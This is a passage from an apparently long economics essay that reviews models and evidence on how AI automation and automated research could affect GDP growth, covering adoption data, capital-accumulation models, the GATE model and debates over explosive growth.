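| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

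At the start of 2027, the three paths differ by no more than about two percent of GDP. That gap would be very hard to detect in the statistics, because nobody can observe what GDP would have been without AI. A year later, the same equations give gains of about 1 percent on the modest path, 3 percent on the substantial path and 8 percent on the extreme path, before allowing for any rise in unemployment. The modest and substantial paths would still be difficult to tell apart. "Almost all" is therefore a slight overstatement for the extreme path, but more than three-quarters of its lead over the modest path appears after 2027.

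Weak effects in today's data are thus compatible with any of the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues make the same point about the labour market, where the effects so far have been small. Either the effects will stay small, or the economy is near the start of a much steeper path.

### Why the growth rate for 2030 cannot be extended

The 15.4 percent growth rate in the extreme scenario is a continuous rate, equivalent to nearly 17 percent a year in official statistics. If it lasted from 2030 to 2050, output would multiply by about 22. If growth instead fell immediately back to 2 percent, output would multiply by 1.5 over the same period. The model gives no reason to expect the higher rate to last that long, because much of the growth comes from AI taking over more cognitive work each year, and the amount left to take over is limited.

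In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work rises by 13 percentage points during 2029. If the same curves continued, it would rise by another 12 points in 2030, 9 in 2031, 5 in 2032 and 3 in 2033. If AI eventually did all cognitive work, the gain per use stayed at its 2030 value, and everyone who lost a job found another, the paper's equations imply that GDP would be about 2.4 to 3.6 times its level without AI, depending on how freely the economy could add capital. This would raise the level of GDP but not permanently raise its growth rate, so faster adoption would concentrate the extra growth into fewer years.

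Growth might not fall all the way back to 2 percent if the gain per use kept rising or robots began to do physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason they give for stopping at 2030. Their model also leaves out most of the feedback from automated research to better AI, so research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound.

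Other omissions could make the forecasts too high. The model has no financial crises or ordinary recessions, and it leaves out the further job losses that can follow when people who lose their jobs spend less. It also omits the boost to demand from building data centres, which could make the forecasts too low. According to Anthropic, the economists who commented on a draft disagreed about the scenarios. Some thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

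### What the public expects

Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 US adults for the paper in August 2026. The survey asked which of eight tasks AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers and how long people who lost their jobs would take to find new ones. It did not ask for a GDP forecast, so Korinek and colleagues ran the model on each person's answers to calculate the GDP gain they implied. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030, the median implied gain was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half ranged from about 3 percent to about 19 percent.

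Anthropic's web page gives the typical respondent's figure as 10 percent. The difference may come from taking the median answer to each question first and then running the model once, which gives roughly that number.

The result depends heavily on how the authors convert the list of tasks into a share of the economy. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the authors count as 71 percent of knowledge work. In the same survey, workers in cognitive occupations gave a median estimate that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their own hours. Using 27 percent instead of 71 percent would cut the GDP gain by more than half.

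### How fast firms are adopting AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the results, reports that 17.3 percent said they had used it in some business function in November 2025, and 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The share was 25.0 percent in the two weeks to November 1. Firms' plans have predicted their AI use fairly well so far. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. About 21 percent were using it in June.

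In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, and they employed 32 percent of workers. Korinek and colleagues nevertheless start their adoption curve at 10 percent, because these firms apply AI to few tasks and only some of the time. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data for that winter, finds that 57 percent of the firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

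The levels therefore cannot be compared with the model, but the speeds give a rough check. The next table shows how quickly the ratio of users to non-users has grown for several technologies, assuming that everyone could eventually adopt them.

| Measure | Period | Change in share | Ratio of users to non-users multiplies each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of power in US factories | About 1900–1920 | 5% to just over 50% | 1.2 |
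| US workers using a computer at work | 1984–1993 | 25% to 47% | 1.1 |
| US workers using generative AI at work | August 2024 – November 2025 | 33% to 41% | 1.3 |
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | Early 2024 – September 2025 | 4.6% to 10% | 1.6 |
| US firms using AI in any function | November 2025 – October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 1.7 |
| Modest scenario | Mid-2026 – 2030 | 10% to 20% | 1.3 |
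| Substantial scenario | Mid-2026 – 2030 | 10% to 40% | 1.7 |
| Extreme scenario | Mid-2026 – 2030 | 10% to 60% | 2.1 |

The growth in the number of firms using AI matches the substantial scenario. If that growth continued, a little over 60 percent of American firms would be using AI at the start of 2030. But the figures for workers, from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), match the modest scenario. Neither series measures the share of work that people do with AI, which also depends on how much each user relies on it. That share could grow faster than the number of users if existing users use AI for more tasks, or more slowly if new users barely use it.

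Executives' own habits suggest that use of AI is still shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but that executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

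The wording of such surveys affects how well they show which scenario is unfolding. According to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, the older Census question found only 10 percent of firms using AI in September 2025 because it counted only AI used in producing goods or services. Shortly afterward, a broader question found 17 percent. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, following an executive order, and now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was formerly called AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) uses spending data instead, and found that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Its data appear to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may well be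 keener on software than the average firm.

Short-term changes in AI use can also be a poor guide to the following year. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the employment-weighted rate of AI use fell in the results for late 2025, with a sharp drop at the largest companies. Large companies' use, measured with the broader question, then rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October.

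### Electricity, computers and the rest of the world

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technologies spread much more slowly than AI does in the faster scenarios. If AI spread at the speed of factory electrification, adoption would take about 17 years to rise from 10 to 60 percent, compared with three and a half years in the extreme scenario. At the speed of workplace computers, it would take even longer.

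There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to rebuild for electricity, but most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, and can start using a chatbot the same afternoon. Letting AI handle insurance claims without supervision takes more work. The insurer has to connect it to old databases, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganise the work of the people who handled the claims. The extreme scenario, in which AI works unaided in 90 percent of its uses, requires this second kind of adoption. Rapid growth in the number of people who have tried a chatbot is therefore only weak evidence for that scenario.

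Adoption also differs between countries. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 78 percent of American firms use AI, compared with 71 percent in Britain, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.3 percent over three years, while German and Australian executives expect 0.9 percent. All four countries are rich, so differences worldwide are probably larger. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

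Even short lags in adoption matter for a forecast of world output in 2030. If the United States followed the extreme scenario and every other country adopted AI just as fast, world output would be 32 percent higher than without AI. If the other countries followed two years late, the gain would be about 14 percent. If they gained nothing from AI, it would be about 8 percent, because the United States produces 26 percent of world output.

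## What happens to growth when machines can replace labour

In the scenarios for 2030, fast growth can't last because AI runs out of office tasks to take over. If machines could also do physical work, including building more machines, output would no longer depend on the number of workers. Its growth would depend on how much each machine produces, how long machines last and how much of the output people invest.

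### Diminishing returns to capital

The standard model of capital accumulation comes from the economist Robert Solow. People invest a fixed share *s* of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, so capital grows at the rate

$$g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K}-\delta$$

Rich countries have roughly three units of capital for every unit of annual output. If an economy with that ratio saves 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital a year, its capital grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. If technology and the workforce stay the same and capital's share of income is a third, output grows by only 1.1 percent a year.

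Even that growth fades, because the same workers have to operate more and more machines. Growth stops once output per unit of capital has fallen from 0.33 to 0.2, because the economy then needs all its saving to replace worn-out machines. By that point the capital stock has a little more than doubled, but output has risen by only 29 percent. Saving 50 percent of output instead of 25 percent would raise final output by 41 percent, but growth would still stop.

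### Output proportional to capital

Now suppose that machines can do every job. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, so *Y* = *aK*, where *a* is the output of one unit of capital in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe this number as how many machines a machine can build per year. Growth is then

$$g = sa-\delta$$

and it doesn't slow down as capital accumulates.

| Output per unit of capital | Growth, saving 25% | Growth, saving 50% |
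|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 45% | 95% |

*Depreciation is 5 percent a year. Growth rates are continuous.*

Full automation therefore need not cause explosive growth. If a unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year, even an economy that invested all its output would grow by only 28 percent a year. Depreciation also slows growth. Failures might destroy 30 percent of the stock of computer chips each year. An economy whose only capital was such chips would shrink by 5 percent a year if it saved 25 percent of its output and each unit of capital produced one unit of output a year.

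The formula also shows that how long the rise in growth takes depends on how fast machines improve. Suppose machines start by producing a third of a unit and improve until they produce a whole one, which raises the growth of capital from 3.3 to 20 percent. That takes about 85 years if they improve by 1.3 percent a year, roughly the historical pace of TFP growth in rich countries. It takes 11 years if they improve by 10 percent a year, and less than 4 years at 30 percent.

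A starting value of one third for output per unit of capital may be too high, because today's ratio includes what workers contribute. If capital earns a third of income, adding a unit of capital without adding workers yields only about a ninth of a unit of output. At that rate, saving 25 percent of output would not cover depreciation.

### Hanson's and Nordhaus's models

Machines that can replace people might become profitable without getting any better. According to Trammell and Korinek, the economist Robin Hanson observed in 2001 that rising wages encourage firms to automate, and that this applies even to machines able to do every task. In the version they build from his idea, firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them. Robots become worth building once

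$$\frac{K}{L}>\frac{1}{\theta}\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where 1/θ is the price of a robot that does one worker's job and α is equipment's share of income. With α at a third, capital per worker has to exceed half the price of the robot.

If capital per worker is $300,000, for example, firms will pay up to $600,000 for such a robot. One that costs $2.4 million is not worth building yet. But if capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year, that robot will be worth building in about 69 years, even if its price never falls.

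Growth would not jump on that date. The first robots would earn the same return as ordinary equipment, which in this example is too low to sustain growth through capital alone. Rapid growth would require cheaper robots or better technology. Trammell and Korinek conclude that such growth will probably come eventually if machines can do all work, however expensive they are, but this argument can't be used to predict when.

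The economist William Nordhaus considered machines that are good but imperfect substitutes for people, with an elasticity of substitution above one. In that case, labour's share of income falls toward zero as capital accumulates. Wages still rise rapidly, because capital becomes extremely plentiful and workers still add something that machines don't.

An elasticity above one doesn't guarantee lasting growth either. If the same economy as before had an elasticity of 2, output per unit of capital would fall toward 1/27 as machines accumulated, far too little to cover depreciation. For growth to last, machines must also become more productive. If they keep doing so, growth accelerates, and the stock of robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

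### Full automation in 20 years or 5

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models an economy in which machines automate work task by task. Its simulations start with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks. The tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so a shortage of labour in the tasks machines cannot yet do holds back total output.

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
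|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Growth takes off earlier, toward the same rate | Collapse after about 3 years |

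The eventual growth rate doesn't depend on how long automation takes. Once machines can do everything, growth is (*A* − ρ − δ)/η, where *A* is output per unit of capital (0.5), ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (0.04), δ is depreciation (0.1) and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time (2). These values give 0.36/2, or 18 percent. The result depends more on these four assumptions than on anything specific to AI. For example, setting η to 3 would reduce it to 12 percent.

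Growth of 18 percent a year also requires people to save far more than they do now. Under the model's saving formula, they save 56 percent of output in the long run. If they saved 25 percent instead, the fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year, barely faster than in the business-as-usual scenario.

Investment also matters more than automation for the level of output. If the capital stock stayed at its starting level, automating every remaining task would raise output by only 31 percent, because the same machines would have to cover more tasks.

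Wages collapse before automation is complete because too many workers compete for too few remaining tasks. With the starting capital stock, this happens when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. Some people then have to work on tasks that machines can also do, and they earn no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work. With the paper's parameters, their wages are about 36 percent of the starting level.

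In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do. Wages collapse at first, then begin to recover around year 9, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also calculate how growth depends on the pace of automation when some tasks always remain for people to do. With their parameters, long-run growth is twice the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, up to 18 percent. Automating more than 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year doesn't raise long-run growth further, because the economy can't accumulate capital any faster.

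### GATE's loop from computing to growth

Korinek and Suh choose the date of full automation in advance. *GATE* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI, instead models how quickly investment would lead to full automation. Investment in chips and research provides more computing power and more efficient software, which allow AI to do more tasks. Part of the additional output then funds further investment.

The model divides computing power between training better AI systems and running existing ones. By default, training an AI able to do every task takes 10<sup>36.5</sup> operations, counting software improvements as additional computing. That is about 63 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Epoch AI takes this figure from an earlier estimate based partly on the human brain and evolution, and considers anything from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> plausible.

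Running the AI also takes computing power. Matching one worker's output takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a year for the easiest task and 10<sup>24</sup> for the hardest. The world's initial supply of 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year could therefore run only about ten thousand AI workers on the hardest task. Better software and more chips would quickly raise that number.

People and AI then produce output together. Their tasks complement each other, as in Korinek and Suh's model, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks here is about 0.6. The next table uses GATE's formula to show how much effective labour could rise if there were unlimited AI workers for every task AI can do.

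| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective labour if people move to the remaining tasks | Effective labour if people stay in their old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 |

*Multiples of what the human workforce would supply without AI.*

These are ceilings on the level of effective labour, so growth stays high only while AI keeps taking over more tasks. But partial automation can still produce very fast growth for a while, because an economy that goes from 0 to 30 percent automation in a few years can more than double its effective labour in that time.

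In the default simulation in Potlogea and Ho (2025), *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth exceeds 20 percent a year when AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), gives growth rates during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent, depending on the simulation.

GATE's default simulation projects world growth of 23 percent in 2027, while the IMF now forecasts 3.4 percent. Potlogea and Ho call the default "far too aggressive to be plausible", and GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, also has doubts about it. Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and considers the qualitative results more reliable than the numbers.

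In the model, the best plan is to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project had announced $500 billion. The model assumes a single planner who knows that AI will eventually do every task. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward even slightly could justify enormous spending before AI produces much.

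Epoch AI added three optional assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The first two assumptions reduce initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

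### Economists' objections and Epoch's reply

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the model in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both give the 2027 prediction about a one in a thousand chance of coming true. Fradkin points out that much of GDP, such as the stock of housing, is hard to expand quickly. Benzell adds that world growth this large would require large gains even from people who mine ore by hand or clean for a living.

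Epoch's researchers don't defend the 2027 figure either, so the more important objections concern the model's structure. Benzell sees little justification for the curve that converts computing power into automation, even though everything else in the model depends on it. He also objects to using a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. Washing hair and cutting it complement each other, but it's hard to say how well trimming a hedge could substitute for driving a bus.

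Fradkin doubts that automating a task always raises productivity by much. Software now transcribes the podcast, but the hosts would probably not have made transcripts otherwise, so it saves them little work.

Potlogea and Ho tell sceptics that some AI researchers consider GATE too cautious, because it leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI and limits how quickly AI could improve itself. They also argue that the three brakes already cover several common objections, and that adding more brakes until growth looks normal would build the desired answer into the model. They conclude that people should not be confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

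The investment result is a better test of the model than the dispute over 2027, because 2025 is over and nobody invested close to $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain it. A more likely explanation is that real investors lack the planner's certainty and that software can't do physical work by itself. The launch announcement attributes some of the model's unrealistic predictions to this second problem, since GATE assumes that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other new equipment.

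GATE shows that bottlenecks between tasks need not prevent very fast growth, provided AI can do a large share of all work. It is much less informative about when that might happen. Epoch AI's 2025 impact report lists calibrating the model with real-world data as work still to do.

### When saving can sustain automation

The formula for a fully automated economy uses a fixed saving rate, but automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines. People who live mostly on capital income currently save more than those who live on wages, so this shift could raise the saving rate. But retirees who spend down their wealth also own much of the world's capital, so the shift could instead lower it.

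Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can fund itself. They define *breakaway* as the point at which saving from capital and "artificial labour" covers all the investment needed for further automation. Before breakaway, automation partly depends on the savings of workers, whose incomes it may be reducing, so automating too fast can undermine its own funding.

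Suppose the people who own machines and AI workers receive 40 percent of income and save half of it. Their savings provide 20 percent of output for investment. If continued automation requires 25 percent, human workers have to supply the other 5. If automation then raises the owners' share of income to 60 percent, they can supply 30 percent and no longer need human workers' savings.

This could hold even if the latest round of automation slightly reduced output, because the owners would save from a larger share of it. But breakaway lasts only if each further step generates enough extra saving to fund the extra investment it requires. An economy can also reach breakaway and still grow slowly, because the condition concerns who pays for the machines, not how productive they are.

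Trammell and Korinek find that once an economy has automated production, the saving rate can't fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating. This assumes that machines keep getting more productive at a steady rate and that people's preferences stay within ordinary bounds. A shortage of saving is therefore more likely to slow the approach to full automation than to end fast growth afterward.

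AI may also need data that only real work can provide. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), firms generate data as they perform each task, and those data make machines better at it. If the capital stock is fixed, automation eventually becomes very slow, with the share of tasks that people do declining as a power of time. If that share fell in proportion to 1/*t*, for example, it would shrink tenfold between year 10 and year 100, while a share that fell by 5 percent a year would shrink about a hundredfold.

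With a growing capital stock, the same model produces runaway growth, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. This happens even when tasks strongly complement each other, additional data bring steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. More machines produce more data, which improve existing machines and let them take over new tasks. Capital and labour need only be perfect substitutes within each task, whereas Nordhaus's model requires them to be close substitutes across the economy beforehand.

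Capital accumulation determines whether the feedback is slow or explosive, so anything that limits how quickly firms can build machines also limits how quickly growth can rise. This result is useful even though infinite output can't be a literal forecast.

### Construction, energy and scarce resources

Machines can't help to build other machines until somebody finishes them. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 chip plants begun between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. If all investment takes two years to become usable, the growth rate of a fully automated economy satisfies

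$$g+\delta=s\,a\,e^{-2g}$$

The delay between starting to build machines and using them reduces fast growth much more than slow growth. A growth rate that would have been 3.3 percent becomes 2.9 percent, while 20 percent becomes 14 percent and 95 percent becomes 40 percent. This is because a faster-growing economy was smaller, relative to its current size, when it began building the machines that are entering use today.

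Expanding quickly also makes each new machine more expensive, because suppliers run short of parts, tools and skilled people. GATE represents this with adjustment costs, which are especially steep for chips. Its default formula implies the following prices.

| Chips added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Average cost, as a multiple of the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
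| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

Since 30 percent of chips fail each year in the model, the investment in the first row only keeps the stock constant. The costs for buildings and ordinary machinery rise less steeply. Epoch AI writes in its documentation that, with a one-year adjustment time, investing an amount equal to the whole capital stock in one year wastes "around 70%" of the money. The formula gives a loss of 27 percent, so the 70 percent is probably the share that becomes capital, not the share lost.

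These costs make a very fast rise in growth expensive, but they don't rule it out. GATE's planner pays them because the expected gains are so large, and better software can increase effective computing without new chips. Real investors who were less sure of the gains would probably build more slowly.

Energy is more likely to limit how long fast growth lasts than how quickly it begins. By default, GATE caps the energy available for computing at 1 percent of what the Earth radiates into space, because waste heat could otherwise damage the environment. The cap is about 100 times humanity's current energy use. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would reach the cap in about 15 years, compared with more than 150 years at 3 percent. More efficient machines would delay the limit, but shortages of power plants or grid connections could slow growth much earlier.

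Land and minerals can hold growth back too, since people can't make more of them. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource a 10 percent share of output, capital accumulation eventually stops, even in the business-as-usual scenario. Their simulation has no other technological progress to offset the shortage.

Growth can continue if total factor productivity (TFP) keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent and show that, at a 5 percent share, long-run growth in a fully automated economy is 20 times TFP growth. TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year would eventually support output growth of 26 percent a year. But if the economy saves 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital a year and starts with annual output equal to a third of its capital stock, growth begins at about 4.5 percent and takes about 65 years to reach 11 percent.

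## Automated research and self-reinforcing growth

Machines that did both research and ordinary work could improve technology faster than it has improved in the past. They could also start a feedback loop in which better technology supplies more researchers, who improve it further. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### The idea-production equation

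The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard description of research in 1995. In his equation, the growth rate of technology is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where *A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is its rate of improvement per year, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research can run in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find. If it is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that the same research team can achieve.

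For growth to stay constant, research effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts this ratio at 0.32 for US total factor productivity (TFP), based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort has to grow about 4 percent a year to sustain TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year, and almost ninefold each time TFP doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Bloom's evidence shows the same need for ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

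A one-off increase in research effort therefore raises growth only temporarily, even if the increase is permanent. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by ten overnight and effort then stayed at that level. With λ at 1, TFP growth would jump from 1.3 to 13 percent a year, then halve within two and a half years. If effort instead resumed its usual 4 percent growth from the higher level, TFP would end up about twice as high as it would otherwise have been (a level effect) and would again grow by 1.3 percent a year.

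Research by people leads to steady growth because better technology no longer produces more people. Rich countries have expanded research through population growth and by moving more workers into research jobs, and neither process speeds up as technology improves. Davidson thinks stagnation is also highly plausible this century, because the number of researchers would grow more slowly if population growth slowed.

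### Research effort that grows with technology

AI could restore the link between technology and the supply of researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the simplest version, in which AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A* and technology's growth rate becomes proportional to

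$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of technology multiplies its growth rate by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.41. If β is 2 instead, each doubling halves the growth rate, even though the number of researchers also doubles. In the next table, both cases start at 3 percent growth and are shown with the borderline case, in which growth stays constant.

| Doubling of technology | Years it takes, β = 0.5 | Years it takes, β = 1 | Years it takes, β = 2 |
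|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.5 | 23.1 | 33 |
| Second | 13.8 | 23.1 | 67 |
| Third | 9.8 | 23.1 | 133 |
| Fourth | 6.9 | 23.1 | 267 |

*λ is 1 in every column.*

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 67 years. The time growth takes to rise from one rate, *g*<sub>1</sub>, to a higher one, *g*<sub>2</sub>, is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda-\beta}\left(\frac{1}{g_1}-\frac{1}{g_2}\right)$$

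With λ − β at 0.5, growth takes 60 years to rise from 3 to 30 percent. Most of the rise comes late, with growth still only 6 percent after 33 years. Technology improves a hundredfold over the 60 years. If growth rose in a straight line over the same period, technology would improve about 20,000-fold, so the straight-line formula is unsuitable for forecasts that assume this kind of feedback.

Past data are better evidence of whether a loop would accelerate than of how fast it would. If technology has grown faster than the research effort behind it, λ/β is above one, which Epoch AI describes as the conventional test for an explosion. But a λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 gives the same ratio as a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.1. The two cases look identical as long as research effort grows steadily, yet after automation the second takes 300 years to achieve the same increase that the first achieves in 60.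 Epoch AI cites limits on parallel research as a reason an explosion might come late.

### Why the model's infinity is not a forecast

When λ exceeds β, the equation has a singularity, a date at which technology becomes infinite. An economy with finite energy and materials can't reach infinite output, so the equation must stop describing it before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The equation may still describe much of the rise well, as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run short of food.

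Ord's more specific objection concerns the time each round of improvement takes. Someone has to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*. Suppose the level of technology starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If improvement is continuous, the level becomes infinite after one year. If improvements arrive once a year, the level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is extraordinary growth but finite on every date.

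Ord proves that technology can become infinite on a finite date only if the time between generations of technology shrinks toward zero fast enough. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers do the research that doubles their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real generation times probably can't shrink like this. AI can improve the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades.

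If generation times reach a floor and each generation improves AI by the same percentage, growth climbs, levels off at a high constant rate, and later falls as the technology approaches its limits. This resembles the growth paths used earlier to calculate GDP, which have a transition, a peak and an end to fast growth. The minimum generation time and the improvement per generation might set the peak. If each generation is 50 percent better than the last, AI improves at a continuous rate of 41 percent a year with one-year generations and 162 percent with three-month ones.

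### Roodman's extrapolation and Davidson's 2021 report

Until the late nineteenth century, new ideas raised output, higher output allowed more people to survive, and the larger population produced more ideas. Davidson thinks this loop explains why world output accelerated for so long and why the acceleration stopped. After about 1880, families in industrialising countries had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the link between output and population. AI systems could restore the loop by doing the research that additional people once did.

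David Roodman fitted a power-law curve to world output since 10,000 BC. When extrapolated, the curve reaches infinity in 2047, but it fits recent history poorly. On this type of curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before output becomes infinite, so it should have roughly quadrupled between 1960, when 87 years were left, and 2026, when 21 are. Growth is no faster now than it was in 1960. The extrapolation is better evidence that growth can accelerate for a long time than of what growth will be this century.

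Davidson wrote his 2021 report to check an estimate by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She put the probability of AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Davidson concluded that economics gave no strong reason to dismiss such numbers. He thought explosive growth, meaning growth above 30 percent a year, was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively gave it a 30 percent probability this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. On that figure, a 50 percent chance of developing such AI would imply about a 15 percent chance of explosive growth, ignoring other causes.

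### Adding three points or multiplying by ten

One of Davidson's arguments is that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise would have a precedent. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, objects that this ratio depends on the starting growth rate, which nobody knows well. If growth started at 0.03 percent, it rose a hundredfold, and if it started at zero, the ratio is infinite. In each case, growth rose by about 3 percentage points. Jones therefore thinks there is a historical precedent for a 3-point rise but none for anything like a 30-point rise.

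Jones adds that income per person growing at 30 percent a year would be about a thousand times as high after 25 years (more precisely, about 700 times). American income is now only about 100 times what people need to survive, so he says the economy would have to repeat all of history's gains ten times over. This overstates the task, because in proportional terms a thousandfold rise is only 1.5 times as much progress as a hundredfold one. That much growth in 25 years would still be unprecedented.

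Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive and says he now relies on it less. But he imagines an economist in 1600 using Jones's argument to wrongly dismiss 3 percent growth because growth had only ever risen by 0.3 points. He also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which rules out starting rates near zero.

The right comparison depends on what caused the acceleration. If a feedback loop caused it, each doubling of technology should multiply the growth rate by the same factor. If growth instead jumped once, in the nineteenth century, from near zero, a pattern Jones also considers possible, there is only one event to learn from. Davidson's example shows that unprecedented growth can happen, but it doesn't make 30 percent growth likely.

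They also disagree about whether such an increase would require rebuilding the economy. Davidson points out that giving everyone the consumption of people who spend $1 million a year would raise average income about a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30 percent growth. He thinks this wouldn't need much new infrastructure, which is hard to believe because rich people's consumption includes large houses. Jones expects owners of existing equipment and workers with outdated skills to resist rapid change. He also thinks research would have to wait for experiments. If an AI system needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, getting the answer would take years, however fast the system was. In Ord's terms, such experiments set a minimum generation time.

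### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth. The first combines research with the accumulation of machines. Suppose doubling every input that investment can expand, including AI workers, multiplies output by 2<sup>*d*</sup> without any new ideas. If AI does all the work, part of the additional output can pay for more machines and more research, and growth accelerates when

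$$d+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}>1$$

With λ/β at 0.32, *d* has to exceed 0.68 for economic growth to accelerate. If land and other natural resources earn 5 percent of income and everything else can expand, *d* is about 0.95. Research would slow down if its workforce grew only in proportion to technology, because λ/β is well below one. Growth in the whole economy would still accelerate, because output could also pay for more machines.

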